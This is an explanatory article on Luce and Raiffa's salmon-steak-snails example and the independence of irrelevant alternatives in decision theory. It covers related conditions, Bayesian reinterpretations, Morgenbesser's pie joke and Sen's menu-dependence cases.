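# Luce and Raiffa's salmon, steak and snails example against the independence of irrelevant alternatives

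## The condition that the diner appears to break

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa describe a diner who orders salmon when a restaurant offers salmon or steak, but switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The diner wants neither snails nor frog's legs, but learning that they are available changes the diner's choice between salmon and steak.

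The example belongs to decision theory, the study of how people choose and of what makes a choice rational. Much of that theory rests on conditions that link a person's choice on one occasion to the same person's choice on another. One of the simplest, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that a person who chooses an option from a list also choose it from every shorter list that still contains it. The diner appears to break this condition by ordering steak from the long list but salmon when the snails and frog's legs are removed. The reason sounds sensible, since a kitchen that serves snails probably knows how to cook a steak. The apparent violation matters beyond this example because conditions of this kind are central to demand theory, social choice theory and decision theory, as the economist Amartya Sen noted in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), which attacks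 them.

### Menus and choice functions

Take a finite set of options, say all the dishes that a kitchen can cook. A menu is any non-empty part of that set: the options from which a person chooses on a given occasion. A choice function c is a rule that assigns to each menu A exactly one option on it, written c(A). The rule covers every menu, including those the person never happens to face. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, use the term "choice problem" for a menu and state IIA in one line:

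If A ⊆ B and c(B) ∈ A, then c(A) = c(B).

Here A ⊆ B means that every option on menu A is also on menu B, and c(B) ∈ A means that the person's choice from the larger menu is also on the smaller one. When both hold, the condition requires the person to choose the same option from both menus.

The formula goes from larger menus to smaller ones, but it also restricts what can happen when a menu grows. When one dish z is added to a menu A, the person chooses either z or a dish that was already on A. In the second case, IIA requires that dish to be the one they chose from A before. IIA therefore rules out a switch from one old dish to another, which is what happens in the restaurant.

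Three dishes are enough to check this by hand. We can use salmon, steak and snails, with snails standing for both of the extra dishes. These make seven possible menus, three of which have only one dish and so offer no choice. We can compare a steady diner with a switching one on the other four.

| Menu | Steady diner | Switching diner |
|---|---|---|
| salmon, steak | salmon | salmon |
| salmon, snails | salmon | salmon |
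| steak, snails | steak | steak |
| salmon, steak, snails | salmon | steak |

The steady diner satisfies IIA, choosing salmon from the full menu and from both pairs that include it. The pair of steak and snails doesn't include salmon, so the choice from the full menu places no restriction on it. The switching diner differs in only one cell, choosing steak from the full menu. IIA therefore requires the diner to choose steak from the menu of salmon and steak, but the diner orders salmon.

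### One ranking for all the choices

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) begins with an observer who knows what somebody chooses from every menu but knows nothing else about the person or the options. The observer would probably look first for a single ranking of the options, without ties, such that the person always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. Such a ranking exists exactly when the choice function satisfies IIA. This equivalence is the main reason theorists care about the condition.

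One half of this is easy to prove. Suppose a ranking explains all the choices, and take menus A ⊆ B with c(B) ∈ A. The option c(B) ranks above everything else on B. Since everything on A is also on B, c(B) ranks above everything else on A too, so c(A) = c(B).

Conversely, any choice function that satisfies IIA can be represented by a ranking. The ranking places x above y when the person chooses x from the menu of x and y alone. It contains no circles. If x is above y and y is above z, the person must choose x from all three. If they chose y, then by IIA they would also choose y from x and y, but they choose x from that pair. If they chose z, then by IIA they would also choose z from y and z, but they choose y from that pair. Since they choose x from all three, by IIA they also choose x from x and z, so x is above z. The ranking also matches the person's choices from larger menus. By IIA,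 the option they choose from a menu B is also their choice from every pair consisting of that option and another on B, so it ranks above all the others on B.

With three dishes, six of the 24 possible choice functions satisfy IIA, one for each way to rank the dishes. With four dishes, only 24 of 20,736 satisfy it. This restriction is useful to theorists because a single ranking of ten options predicts the choice from all 1,023 menus that can be made from them.

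No single ranking of the dishes fits the diner's choices, because the diner prefers salmon to steak before the snails appear and steak to salmon afterward. Kalai and colleagues therefore use the restaurant, with chicken in place of salmon, as their first example of a choice function that violates IIA.

The equivalence depends on having choices from every menu. Suppose a person only ever faces pairs, and chooses a from a and b, b from b and c, and c from a and c. None of these pairs contains another, so the choices cannot violate IIA, but they form a cycle that no ranking fits. If the person also has to choose from all three options, they will violate IIA, because whichever option they take loses in one of the pairs. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, credit the result for complete collections of menus to a 1959 paper by the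 economist Kenneth Arrow, and show that the restriction matters in bargaining, where the "menu" is a convex set of possible agreements. With two bargainers, they construct a solution that satisfies IIA and never picks an agreement that both sides could improve on, but still yields a cycle of four agreements, each preferred to the next. The restaurant example does not require choices from every menu, because two menus, one inside the other, are enough for the violation.

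A second attraction of IIA is that a person who satisfies it ends up with the same option whether they choose from the whole menu at once or in steps, so a theorist can leave the order of the questions out of the model. Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who violates IIA by choosing a from the menu of a, b and c, but b from the menu of a and b. Asked to choose from all three at once, this person picks a. Asked first whether they want c and, if not, which of a and b they want, they end up with b. Anyone who controls the order of the questions therefore has some control over the result.

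The condition implies little more than this. Rubinstein and Salant point out that a person who always chooses the option that makes them least happy still satisfies IIA, because those choices can also be explained by a ranking, the reverse of the ranking by happiness.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish two uses of IIA and related conditions. Theorists can treat them as hypotheses about behaviour, in which case a violation is evidence that people do not behave that way, or as requirements of rationality, in which case a violation is a fault in the person. The diner's switch is a problem mainly for the second use, because the diner doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

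### Two other conditions with the same name

The literature also uses the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on voting and for a condition on probabilities.

Arrow introduced the voting condition in his 1951 work on how to combine the rankings of a group's members into a group ranking. It requires that the group's ranking of x against y depend only on how each member ranks x against y. The condition concerns changes in the members' preferences over a fixed set of options, whereas in the restaurant the menu changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates the condition with two sets of ballots. Three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB in the first set, and BAC, CAB and BCA in the second. Each voter ranks A and C in the same order both times, so the group must also rank A and C the same way both times. Majority voting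 on each pair satisfies the condition, since C beats A by two votes to one in both cases. A points system that gives two points for first place and one for second violates it, because A and C tie on the first set of ballots but C is ahead of A on the second. The diner's choices have no bearing on Arrow's condition because the diner is one person, with no ballots to combine.

Arrow is partly responsible for the confusion. To motivate the voting condition, he imagined a candidate who dies after the voters have submitted their rankings, and held that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But the death changes the menu and need not change anyone's preferences, so the story seems to fit the condition on choice functions better than the one Arrow was defending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars still disagree about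 whether Arrow mixed up the two conditions.

Luce introduced the condition on probabilities in 1959. It applies to people who do not always choose the same thing from the same menu, and it requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is available. Suppose a customer orders salmon 60 per cent of the time and steak 40 per cent when those are the only dishes. If snails join the menu and take 10 per cent of the orders, the remaining 90 per cent must split into 54 for salmon and 36 for steak, which keeps the odds at three to two.

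Luce regarded his axiom as the probabilistic form of Arrow's principle. Paramesh Ray, who compared several of the conditions called IIA in 1973, put it in "a different category altogether". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) largely supports Luce's view, provided that "Arrow's principle" means the condition on choices and not the one on voting. The paper proves that Luce's axiom holds exactly when the options a person sometimes chooses from each menu are the best ones according to some ranking, possibly with ties, and the person breaks the ties with consistent probabilities. For somebody who always makes the same choice from the same menu, Luce's axiom and IIA for choice functions are equivalent.

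The restaurant example therefore applies directly to the condition for choice functions. It also applies to Luce's axiom if the diner is certain to order salmon from the short menu and steak from the long one, because the odds between the two dishes then change from all salmon to all steak.

### Chernoff's condition, property alpha and ties

The condition on choice functions is often called Chernoff's condition, after a 1954 paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, or property alpha, Sen's name for it. Peters and Wakker trace it back to John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining and list several more conditions that are equivalent to it in their setting, where the person chooses exactly one option from each menu. When ties are possible, some of these conditions are no longer equivalent.

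If ties are allowed, the single choice c(A) becomes a set C(A), which contains every option on A that the person might acceptably choose. Property alpha, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* states it, requires that whatever is acceptable on a large menu remain acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if A ⊆ B, then C(B) ∩ A ⊆ C(A). The weak axiom of revealed preference, a stronger condition that economists often use, requires that if anything acceptable on B is still available on A, then C(A) = C(B) ∩ A. Alpha allows options that were unacceptable on the large menu to become acceptable on the small one alongside those that were already acceptable, but the weak axiom does not.

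A customer might find salmon and steak equally acceptable when only those two are available, but accept only salmon when snails are also available. The customer also chooses salmon over snails, and snails over steak. These choices satisfy alpha, because salmon, the only acceptable dish on the full menu, is acceptable on every smaller menu that includes it. They violate the weak axiom, and no ranking explains them even if ties are allowed, because salmon and steak would have to tie while snails ranked both below and above them. So with ties, alpha no longer guarantees a ranking. A ranking also requires what Sen called property beta, which says that if two options are both acceptable on a small menu, then either both or neither must be acceptable on a larger one. Alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom.

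A weaker requirement is that comparing options two at a time can explain a person's choices, even if the comparisons do not form a ranking. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) cites another result of Sen's, that this requires alpha together with property gamma, under which an option acceptable on each of two menus stays acceptable on the combined menu. Luce and Raiffa's diner passes this test because salmon is the only dish on the full menu that is at least as good as each of the others.

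When C(A) always has one member, beta is trivial and the weak axiom reduces to IIA. The diner's two orders look like this simpler case, but a diner who was indifferent between salmon and steak could order salmon the first time and steak the second without violating anything. The diner in the story wants salmon and not steak from the short menu, and the reverse from the long one. This breaks alpha even when ties are allowed, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that it also violates a still weaker condition, which forbids only such a complete reversal.

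Some defenders of alpha keep the formula but hold that it was only ever meant for changes of menu that leave the person's information about the options unchanged. On their view, the example falls outside its scope because the news of the snails changes the diner's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* records this reply but doubts how far anyone can separate the intended cases from the others without using criteria of the same type as alpha.

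## The diner in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant

Luce and Raiffa told the restaurant story to show the limits of a condition that they continued to use. In their version, a man looking for dinner in an unfamiliar city enters a modest restaurant. The waiter tells him there is no written menu, but he can have broiled salmon for $2.50 or steak for $4.00. In a first-rate restaurant the man would order steak, but he knows nothing about this kitchen and the steak costs more, so he orders salmon. The waiter soon returns and apologizes that the chef forgot to mention fried snails and frog's legs, at $4.50 each. The man detests both and would prefer salmon to either, but he welcomes the news and changes his order to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve such dishes, so he now thinks the steak is less likely to be bad.

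Some of these details matter to the argument. The waiter corrects himself during the same visit, so the steak is the same before and after the man switches his order, and only his knowledge of the restaurant has changed. The man dislikes snails and frog's legs, so he would not order either. Retellings often change such details. Kirchsteiger and Puppe's *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences* (1996), for example, openly makes the diner a woman who likes frog's legs.

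### The axiom behind the story

The story comes from the book's chapter on decisions under uncertainty, which Cambridge University Press republished as Luce and Raiffa (2012), *Individual decision making under uncertainty*. The chapter is about a person who must choose one of several acts when the merit of each depends on the "state of nature", a fact that affects the result and is unknown to the chooser. There are no other players, unlike in a game, where the unknown facts are the other players' decisions. Most earlier work on such problems came from statistics. In his account of how the book came about, Luce (1988) recalls that Raiffa took on statistical decision theory when the two divided up the subject at Columbia University.

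In the restaurant, the acts are ordering salmon and ordering steak, and the states are a good kitchen and an ordinary one. The man's switch violates the chapter's Axiom 7, under which adding acts to a problem never makes a non-optimal act optimal. Axiom 7 is property alpha stated for acts.

Luce and Raiffa use the axiom to compare rules for choosing without probabilities for the states. One rule it excludes is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed. A person's regret in a given state is the gap between what they get and the best they could have got in that state. The rule is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

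To illustrate the conflict, suppose the man values a good steak at 10, a bad one at 0, and salmon from either kitchen at 6, all net of price. Now add oysters, worth 14 from a good kitchen and −4 from an ordinary one, and suppose that he learns nothing about the kitchen from seeing them on offer.

| Dish | Good kitchen | Ordinary kitchen | Largest regret without oysters | Largest regret with oysters |
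|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| steak | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| oysters | 14 | −4 | – | 10 |

Salmon has the smaller maximum regret until oysters are added to the menu. Salmon then falls 8 short of the best dinner in a good kitchen, so steak becomes the choice. A man who follows minimax regret therefore switches from salmon to steak because of a dish that he doesn't order and that gives him no information. Chernoff objected to the rule on this ground in 1954, and Axiom 7 is meant to exclude such behaviour. The man in Luce and Raiffa's story also switches from salmon to steak, but he does so after learning something new.

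### News about the kitchen

Luce and Raiffa keep the axiom but require that adding new acts not change the person's information about which state of nature is true. In the restaurant example, the news that snails are available does change that information. When a problem violates this condition, they propose redefining the states of nature so that the availability of an act no longer affects how plausible each state is.

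The same invented numbers, without the oysters, show how the news causes the switch. If p is the chance that the kitchen is good, the expected value of steak is 10p, since a bad steak is worth nothing. Salmon is worth 6 whatever p is, so steak is the better order when p is above 0.6.

Suppose the man starts with p at 0.4. Let snails again stand for both extra dishes, and suppose half of good kitchens serve them but only 5 per cent of ordinary ones do. Out of 100 restaurants like this one, 40 are good, of which 20 serve snails, and 60 are ordinary, of which 3 do. If the waiter's list has no snails, the restaurant is one of the 77 that don't serve them, of which 20 are good, so p falls to about 0.26. If the list has snails, the restaurant is one of the 23 that do, of which 20 are good, so p rises to about 0.87.

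| Dishes on offer | Chance of a good kitchen | Value of salmon | Value of steak | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon, steak | 0.26 | 6 | 2.6 | salmon |
| salmon, steak, snails | 0.87 | 6 | 8.7 | steak |

The man would start with salmon even if he concluded nothing from the absence of snails, because at 0.4 steak is worth only 4. When the waiter corrects himself, the man should go back to 0.4 and work from there, since the list that took him down to 0.26 was wrong.

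Throughout the calculation, a good steak is worth 10, a bad steak 0 and salmon 6, and only p changes. If p stays fixed, each dish has a single expected value and the man's choices follow a single ranking. If snails are worth 1 to him from any kitchen, he ranks steak above salmon and salmon above snails when p is 0.87, and salmon above steak and steak above snails when p is 0.26. He would satisfy IIA if he kept either ranking for every menu.

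Suppose we add to the story that the waiter comes back once more to say that the snails have just run out. The man again has a choice of salmon or steak, but he still knows that this kitchen cooks snails, so his p stays at 0.87 and he keeps his order of steak. He would also have ordered steak from the original two-dish menu if he had read a sufficiently good review beforehand. So he can prefer steak even when snails are unavailable, provided that he has good enough evidence about the restaurant.

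Kirchsteiger and Puppe call a set of menus "information-neutral" when the chooser's beliefs about quality are the same whichever menu they face. The restaurant example gives some reason to doubt that IIA and similar conditions hold even approximately when menus carry only a little information. A man whose p moves from 0.59 to 0.61 reverses his order just as completely as one whose p moves from 0.26 to 0.87. Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove a general result of this kind for choices from pairs. They consider any rule that picks one option from each pair and never picks an option that the chooser is certain is worse. For every such rule, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to information-neutral that lead the person to choose x over y, y over z, and z over x. The theorem doesn't imply that most people hold such beliefs. Under mild further assumptions, though, Kirchsteiger and Puppe show that these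 beliefs fill a region of the possible beliefs and are not just isolated points.

### Redefining the states

Luce and Raiffa's remedy can also be worked out with these numbers. One way to do it is to put the snails into the description of the states, which gives four of them:

- a good kitchen that serves snails, with a chance of 0.20
- a good kitchen that does not, also 0.20
- an ordinary kitchen that serves snails, 0.03
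- an ordinary kitchen that does not, 0.57

The man's acts are now plans he could make before he hears the waiter's list. Always ordering salmon is worth 6, and always ordering steak is worth 4. Ordering steak if there are snails and salmon if there are none is worth 6.62. This plan yields a good steak with probability 0.20, which contributes 2, and salmon with probability 0.77, which contributes 4.62. The reverse plan is worth 3.38.

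Ordering steak only if there are snails is the best of the four plans, and it remains the best if any of the others becomes unavailable. His two orders in the restaurant are parts of this one plan, so they don't violate IIA. Hearing the list before ordering is worth 0.62 to him, because without it he could do no better than 6.

The remedy redefines an option as a plan for which dish to order in which circumstances, rather than a dish. A theorist who redefines options freely could excuse almost any pattern of choice. But this change has an independent reason, because the man would care about the quality of the kitchen even if no one had ever stated Axiom 7.

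### A fixed standard

Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain the case by separating the man's standard from his information. He wants a well-cooked dinner that is worth its price, a standard he could state without mentioning what else the restaurant serves. The menu affects only his beliefs about whether the steak will meet it. This is menu-dependent information, or what Sen later called the "epistemic value of the menu".

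They contrast it with a bargaining example, also from *Games and Decisions*, in which the standard itself refers to the menu. An arbitrator chooses among the outcomes open to two people, considering how far each person falls short of the most they could have had. For illustration, suppose Ann and Ben can split 10 units in any way, and the arbitrator gives them 5 each. Each is then 5 short of the maximum. In a second problem, the only change is that Ann cannot have more than 5. An equal split is still possible, so IIA requires the arbitrator to choose it again. But it would now give Ann her maximum while leaving Ben 5 short of his, and the arbitrator might prefer to give Ann 4 and Ben 6, so that both fall somewhat short.

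The arbitrator has learned nothing new about the value of 5 units to Ann or to Ben. But the arbitrator measures Ann's share against a maximum that depends on the menu, and that maximum has changed. This standard is a menu-dependent criterion, as is minimax regret. Luce and Raiffa's proviso about information does not cover these cases. A diner who already knew how good the kitchen was would have had no reason to switch, but better information about the states of nature would not have kept the arbitrator at the equal split.

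The diner can also be described as having two rankings of dishes. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026), which studies choices that alternate between two preferences, uses the story as an example in which the menu alone determines which ranking applies. This fits his orders but leaves out that both rankings come from a single ranking of dinners, with good steak above salmon and salmon above bad steak.

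Bhardwaj and LiCalzi mention a simple generalization in which one ranking takes over whenever the menu includes any item from a special set, such as snails and frog's legs. Adding more dishes could then never return the man to his old ranking. But if he treats the menu as evidence of the restaurant's quality, more dishes can change his choice back. Suppose that ordinary kitchens are twelve times as likely as good ones to serve frozen pizza, whether or not they also serve snails. A menu with both snails and frozen pizza would put p at about 0.36, and the man would go back to salmon, having switched twice out of the same concern for quality.

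### When the explanation fails

The explanation depends on how much more common snails are in good kitchens than in ordinary ones. With p starting at 0.4, they must be more than 2.25 times as common to raise it above 0.6. In the example they are ten times as common. If half of good kitchens serve snails, the switch makes sense as long as fewer than about 22 per cent of ordinary kitchens do. If the two kinds of kitchen serve them equally often, p stays at 0.4 whether or not snails are on the menu, and the man should order salmon both times. If ordinary restaurants notice that visitors judge them by whether they serve snails, some might add snails to attract customers, and the dish would then be weaker evidence of good cooking.

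Whether the man switches from salmon to steak also depends on his opinion of the restaurant before he hears either list. With the frequencies in the example, he switches if his initial p is between about 0.13 and 0.74. If it is lower, he doubts the kitchen too much for the snails to change his mind, and he still orders salmon. If it is higher, he orders steak from the start, even though the absence of snails lowers his opinion of the kitchen.

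Good cooking must also improve steak more than salmon. The example assumes that salmon is hard to spoil and gives it the same value in both kitchens. If a good kitchen added 10 to the value of salmon, as it does to steak, salmon would be worth 16 there and 6 in an ordinary kitchen. It would beat steak by 6 in either place, so no news about the kitchen could justify a switch. The diner can still have reason to switch if good cooking improves salmon by less. With p at 0.87 after the news, steak still wins if salmon from a good kitchen is worth less than about 9.1.

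Finally, the man must have something to learn about the quality of the cooking. A regular customer who knows it well learns nothing useful from hearing that snails are available tonight. If he still changes from salmon to steak when the waiter mentions them, he must have a reason other than the quality of the kitchen.

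## Morgenbesser's pies and Sen's guests

In a well-known joke, a restaurant customer switches his order, as Luce and Raiffa's diner does, but for no apparent reason. The customer is Sidney Morgenbesser (1921–2004), a Columbia University philosopher who wrote little but is widely remembered for his wit. After dinner, the waitress offers him apple pie or blueberry pie, and he orders the apple. She soon comes back to say that they also have cherry pie. "In that case," says Morgenbesser, "I'll have the blueberry pie."

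Apple corresponds to salmon, blueberry to steak, and cherry to the snails and frog's legs. Morgenbesser picks apple from the short menu and blueberry from the long one, so his choices violate IIA in the same way as the diner's. The diner could explain that he learned something about the steak from seeing snails on the menu. The joke is that Morgenbesser has no such reason, though his "in that case" leads the listener to expect one.

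### Who told the joke

People were already telling the pie joke before Morgenbesser died in August 2004. That January, the philosopher Michael Otsuka copied it from another site, the Atlantic Blog, into a comment on a blog post by Bertram (2004) about a different Morgenbesser remark. The desserts vary between versions. In *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?*, a waiter offers apple pie and lemon tart, and Morgenbesser orders the tart but changes to apple pie on hearing that there is ice cream.

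Neither version gives a date, a restaurant or a witness, and the story may be apocryphal. Otsuka's comment describes it as an illustration of how plausible Arrow's principle is, so it may have begun as a teaching example.

Otsuka then changed his mind twice about what the joke illustrates. He first took the principle to mean that voters who elect x over y will still do so after z joins the ballot. Fifteen minutes later he withdrew this version, which fails if the voters like z best. He now wrote that, correctly stated, the principle is that voters who would elect x when z is available would still elect x when it isn't. Since this goes from the larger menu to the smaller, he concluded that somebody must have misreported the joke. The waitress must have listed all three pies, taken an order for apple, and come back to say that there was no cherry. By the next morning he had decided that the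 original joke was fine, because voters who collectively prefer x to y without z should still prefer x to y with it. He blamed his earlier comments on a pub crawl.

Otsuka was writing about voters, but the joke has one customer and a changing menu, so IIA for choice functions fits it better. In the original, Morgenbesser picks blueberry from three pies and apple from two. Otsuka's altered version swaps these choices. Both versions violate the condition, because the pie he picks from the full list is still on the shorter one, but he doesn't pick it there. A choice function doesn't record the order in which menus are offered, so it makes no difference which list the waitress recites first.

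The order in which the diner learns what is available matters. If he hears the full list first and the snails then run out, he sticks with steak. Reversing the events therefore removes the switch from the restaurant story but leaves the joke as silly as before.

### A sensible order of blueberry pie

We can give Morgenbesser a reason without changing the conversation. Suppose he eats at this restaurant often and knows the cook makes cherry pie only on days when fresh fruit has arrived from the market. On other days the blueberry filling comes out of a tin. Apples keep well, so the apple pie is the same all week. He likes fresh blueberry pie best, then apple, then tinned blueberry, and he doesn't care for cherry.

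When the waitress lists only apple and blueberry, Morgenbesser concludes that the blueberries are tinned and orders apple. When she adds cherry, he knows that the blueberries are fresh, so he says, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry pie." His ranking of desserts does not change.

### An invitation to tea

An extra option can also reveal something bad about the options already available. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, examines a case from Sen's 1993 article in which somebody accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed away if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell the story with coffee and marijuana, and the guest is a woman who met the man inviting her only a few hours earlier. She cares about the company as well as the coffee, and she learns more about the company when the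 offer includes marijuana.

Baccelli doubts that this is a genuine violation of IIA. If the acquaintance offers tea and later adds cocaine, the guest accepts at first and then declines. But if the acquaintance offers both and later withdraws the cocaine, the guest declines both times, because the guest still doesn't want the company of a cocaine user. A choice function doesn't represent the order in which menus are offered, so Baccelli thinks we should ask what the guest would choose from each menu after learning everything that any of the menus could reveal. The guest would then decline in both cases and satisfy IIA.

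Baccelli admits that this argument has a drawback. It treats the menus as successive views of one situation, in which the acquaintance either does or doesn't keep cocaine in the house. We could instead treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation and ask what the guest would have done if the acquaintance had only ever mentioned tea. The guest would have gone, so the violation remains. The second reading seems closer to the usual idea of a choice function, which covers menus that the person never faces.

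### The last apple

Another of Sen's guests faces a basket with one apple in it and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, the guest would have taken the first. This violates IIA, which requires anyone who would take that apple from a basket of two to take it when it is the only one.

The guest learns nothing about the apple from seeing a second one in the basket, and it would taste the same either way. Baccelli considers this the purest of Sen's cases, partly because it doesn't depend on the order of the menus. If someone else takes the second apple while the guest is reaching for the basket, the guest goes back to taking nothing.

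Some rules of politeness lead to repeated violations of IIA. Baccelli extends one of Sen's variations, in which a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the slices are numbered from smallest to largest, the guest takes slice 1 from slices 1 and 2, slice 2 when the host adds slice 3, and slice 3 when the host adds slice 4. Each added slice produces another violation, even though the guest follows the same rule throughout. If the pies in the joke were single slices, with apple the smallest and cherry the largest, this guest would make the same choices as Morgenbesser.

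Sen also describes people who object to the menu itself. In an example that Baccelli takes from a later article, a liberal reader under an authoritarian government buys the official newspaper when a dissident one is also available. When the dissident paper disappears, the reader buys nothing, because he doesn't want anyone to choose for him. In a similar case from Sen's 1993 article, a person who fasts when a good meal is available may eat when only a meagre one is, because going without is a different act when there is little to refuse.

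### Beliefs and standards

Bhattacharyya and colleagues sort such cases by asking whether we can state the person's concern without mentioning the menu. We can for the tea guest, who would rather not mix with drug users. The extra offer changes only what the guest believes about the acquaintance, so this is menu-dependent information, as in the diner's case. The apple guest doesn't want to take the last apple, and whether an apple is the last depends on what else is in the basket, so this is a menu-dependent criterion.

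The same goes for Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator, who moved away from an equal split when Ann's maximum fell from 10 to 5. An arbitrator who insisted on equal shortfalls would give Ann 2.5 and Ben 7.5, leaving each 2.5 below their maximum. If Ann's maximum rose back to 10, the arbitrator would return to the equal split.

Baccelli's point about order suggests another way to tell the two kinds of case apart, by adding the extra option and then removing it. The person keeps whatever they learned from the option, but a standard that depends on the menu gives its original result once the original menu is restored.

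| Chooser | Extra option | Choice without it | Choice with it | Choice after its withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diner | snails | salmon | steak | steak |
| tea guest | cocaine | go to tea | stay away | stay away |
| apple guest | second apple | nothing | an apple | nothing |
| newspaper reader | dissident paper | nothing | official paper | nothing |
| equal-shortfall arbitrator | more than 5 for Ann | Ann 2.5, Ben 7.5 | 5 each | Ann 2.5, Ben 7.5 |

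The test works only if withdrawing the option gives the chooser no new information. For example, if the acquaintance explains convincingly that the offer of cocaine was a joke, the guest might come back.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues find that in both the cases of information and the cases of criteria, the names of the options leave out something the chooser cares about. "Steak" doesn't indicate how good the steak is, and "an apple" doesn't indicate whether anyone else can still have one.

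### Sen's conclusion

Sen concludes that one cannot determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) answers yes. Two statements can contradict each other on their own, but ordering salmon from one menu and steak from another is a contradiction only given some view of what the person wanted from dinner.

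Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that if we describe the options only as fruits, the polite guest violates even a very weak condition of consistency. Once we know that the guest also cares about manners, the choices don't look irrational. So whether the condition is reasonable to impose on those choices depends on what we know about the guest's motives.

Baccelli strengthens the argument by imagining a twin of the tea guest who makes the same choices and starts with the same beliefs, but doesn't mind what company they keep. This twin has no reason to stay away when the acquaintance mentions cocaine. Similarly, a twin of the apple guest who doesn't care about manners has no reason to leave the last apple. Only the twins' choices are incoherent, although the twins differ from the original guests only in what they want. The Morgenbesser of the joke is much like a twin of the diner, since he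 orders in the same pattern but has no concern that would make sense of it.

### Richer descriptions

A defender of IIA can reply that the example lists the options incorrectly. With one apple in the basket, the guest can take the last apple or take nothing. With two, the guest can take an apple and leave one for somebody else. On this description, the option the guest chooses when there are two apples isn't available when there is only one, so IIA doesn't restrict the guest's choice in the one-apple case.

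Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this redescription into a general method. For each option, the theorist groups the menus that contain it, putting two menus together if choosing the option from either is the same act in the respects that matter to the person. The theorist then replaces the option on each menu with a pair, made up of the option and that menu's group, and rewrites the choices to match. For the apple, one group might contain the menus on which it is the only apple and another the menus on which it isn't. The same method handles information if the theorist groups the menus by the prospect they offer. Steak with a 26 per cent chance of a good kitchen then becomes a different option from steak with an 87 per cent chance.

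The groups depend on the kind of act each choice is, not on how bad it is. Suppose taking the only pear is rude, and taking one of many pears is just as rude when the hostess has said she bought the pears but grew the apples herself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues still count these as different acts because they break different rules.

They prove that the rewriting never creates a violation of IIA and can remove one. How much it removes depends on how the menus are grouped. Nothing changes if all the menus containing an option go into one group, but if every menu gets its own group, no choices can violate the condition, which raises the worry that redescription makes IIA empty. Sen had a similar worry. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, quotes his remark that defining the options by how the person thinks of them would be "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency",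 especially when that changes with the menu.

The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura change the menus rather than the options. In their 2009 model, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues present it, a social norm can forbid some options on a menu but always permits at least one. The person never takes a forbidden option, so the theorist removes those options from every menu and checks whether the choices from what remains are consistent. When the basket holds one apple, the norm forbids taking it, so the guest takes nothing. When it holds two, the norm permits taking either, and the guest takes one. These choices satisfy IIA on the reduced menus, because the apple has been removed from the first menu.

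This works for the apple, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms they care about. Somebody who adores mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the only mango in the bowl, but leave the only pear. The arbitrator is also hard to describe as obeying a prohibition, since a large shortfall counts against a settlement without ruling it out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' own method allows for both cases, and they show that Bossert and Suzumura's model is a special case of it.

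In a companion paper, Bossert and Suzumura deal with the epistemic value of menus, where the menu itself gives the chooser information, as it does for the diner and the tea guest. They replace each option with an uncertain prospect, without assigning probabilities, and rebuild the menus from these prospects, which again removes the violations.

In an earlier proposal, from 1996, the economists Baigent and Gaertner keep both the options and the menus but change the rule for choosing. If several options tie for the top of a person's ranking, the person may take any of them, but if one option is alone at the top, the person takes the best of the rest. This rule accounts for the last apple, but it was designed for that case and would not explain the diner's choice.

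A polite guest's choice may depend on more than the menu. Jullien imagines a dinner guest called Mike who won't take the last apple from the plate but accepts it when the host hands it to him. When a drunken guest hands it over, shouting "to hell with good manners", Mike declines. In all three situations he can have the apple or nothing, so a rule that assigns one choice to each menu cannot describe his behaviour. The description would also have to include how the apple reaches him.

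### What the theorist has to know

Bossert and Suzumura see their work as allowing a "peaceful coexistence" between Sen's criticism and the standard theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, even though their own method does the same thing more generally. They accept that the reply succeeds formally, because a theorist who redescribes the options can make the apple guest consistent. But the theorist first has to know that the guest cares about manners, and which manners. Someone who had never heard of the rule about the last apple would have no grounds for grouping one-apple baskets separately from two-apple baskets, and the guest's choices would still look inconsistent to them. The redescription therefore uses the kind of outside information that Sen said was necessary.

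Some economists might answer that they judge only whether choices are coherent given a person's goals, not the goals themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this structural rationality, as opposed to goal rationality, and point out that it still depends on what the goals are. Choices that are coherent for a polite guest may be incoherent for a greedy one. Even listing the options involves assumptions about goals, since a list that says only "apple" and "pear" assumes that the guest cares only about which fruit to eat. Starting from preferences instead of choices doesn't avoid this problem, because the theorist must still decide what the preferences are about before asking whether they form a ranking.

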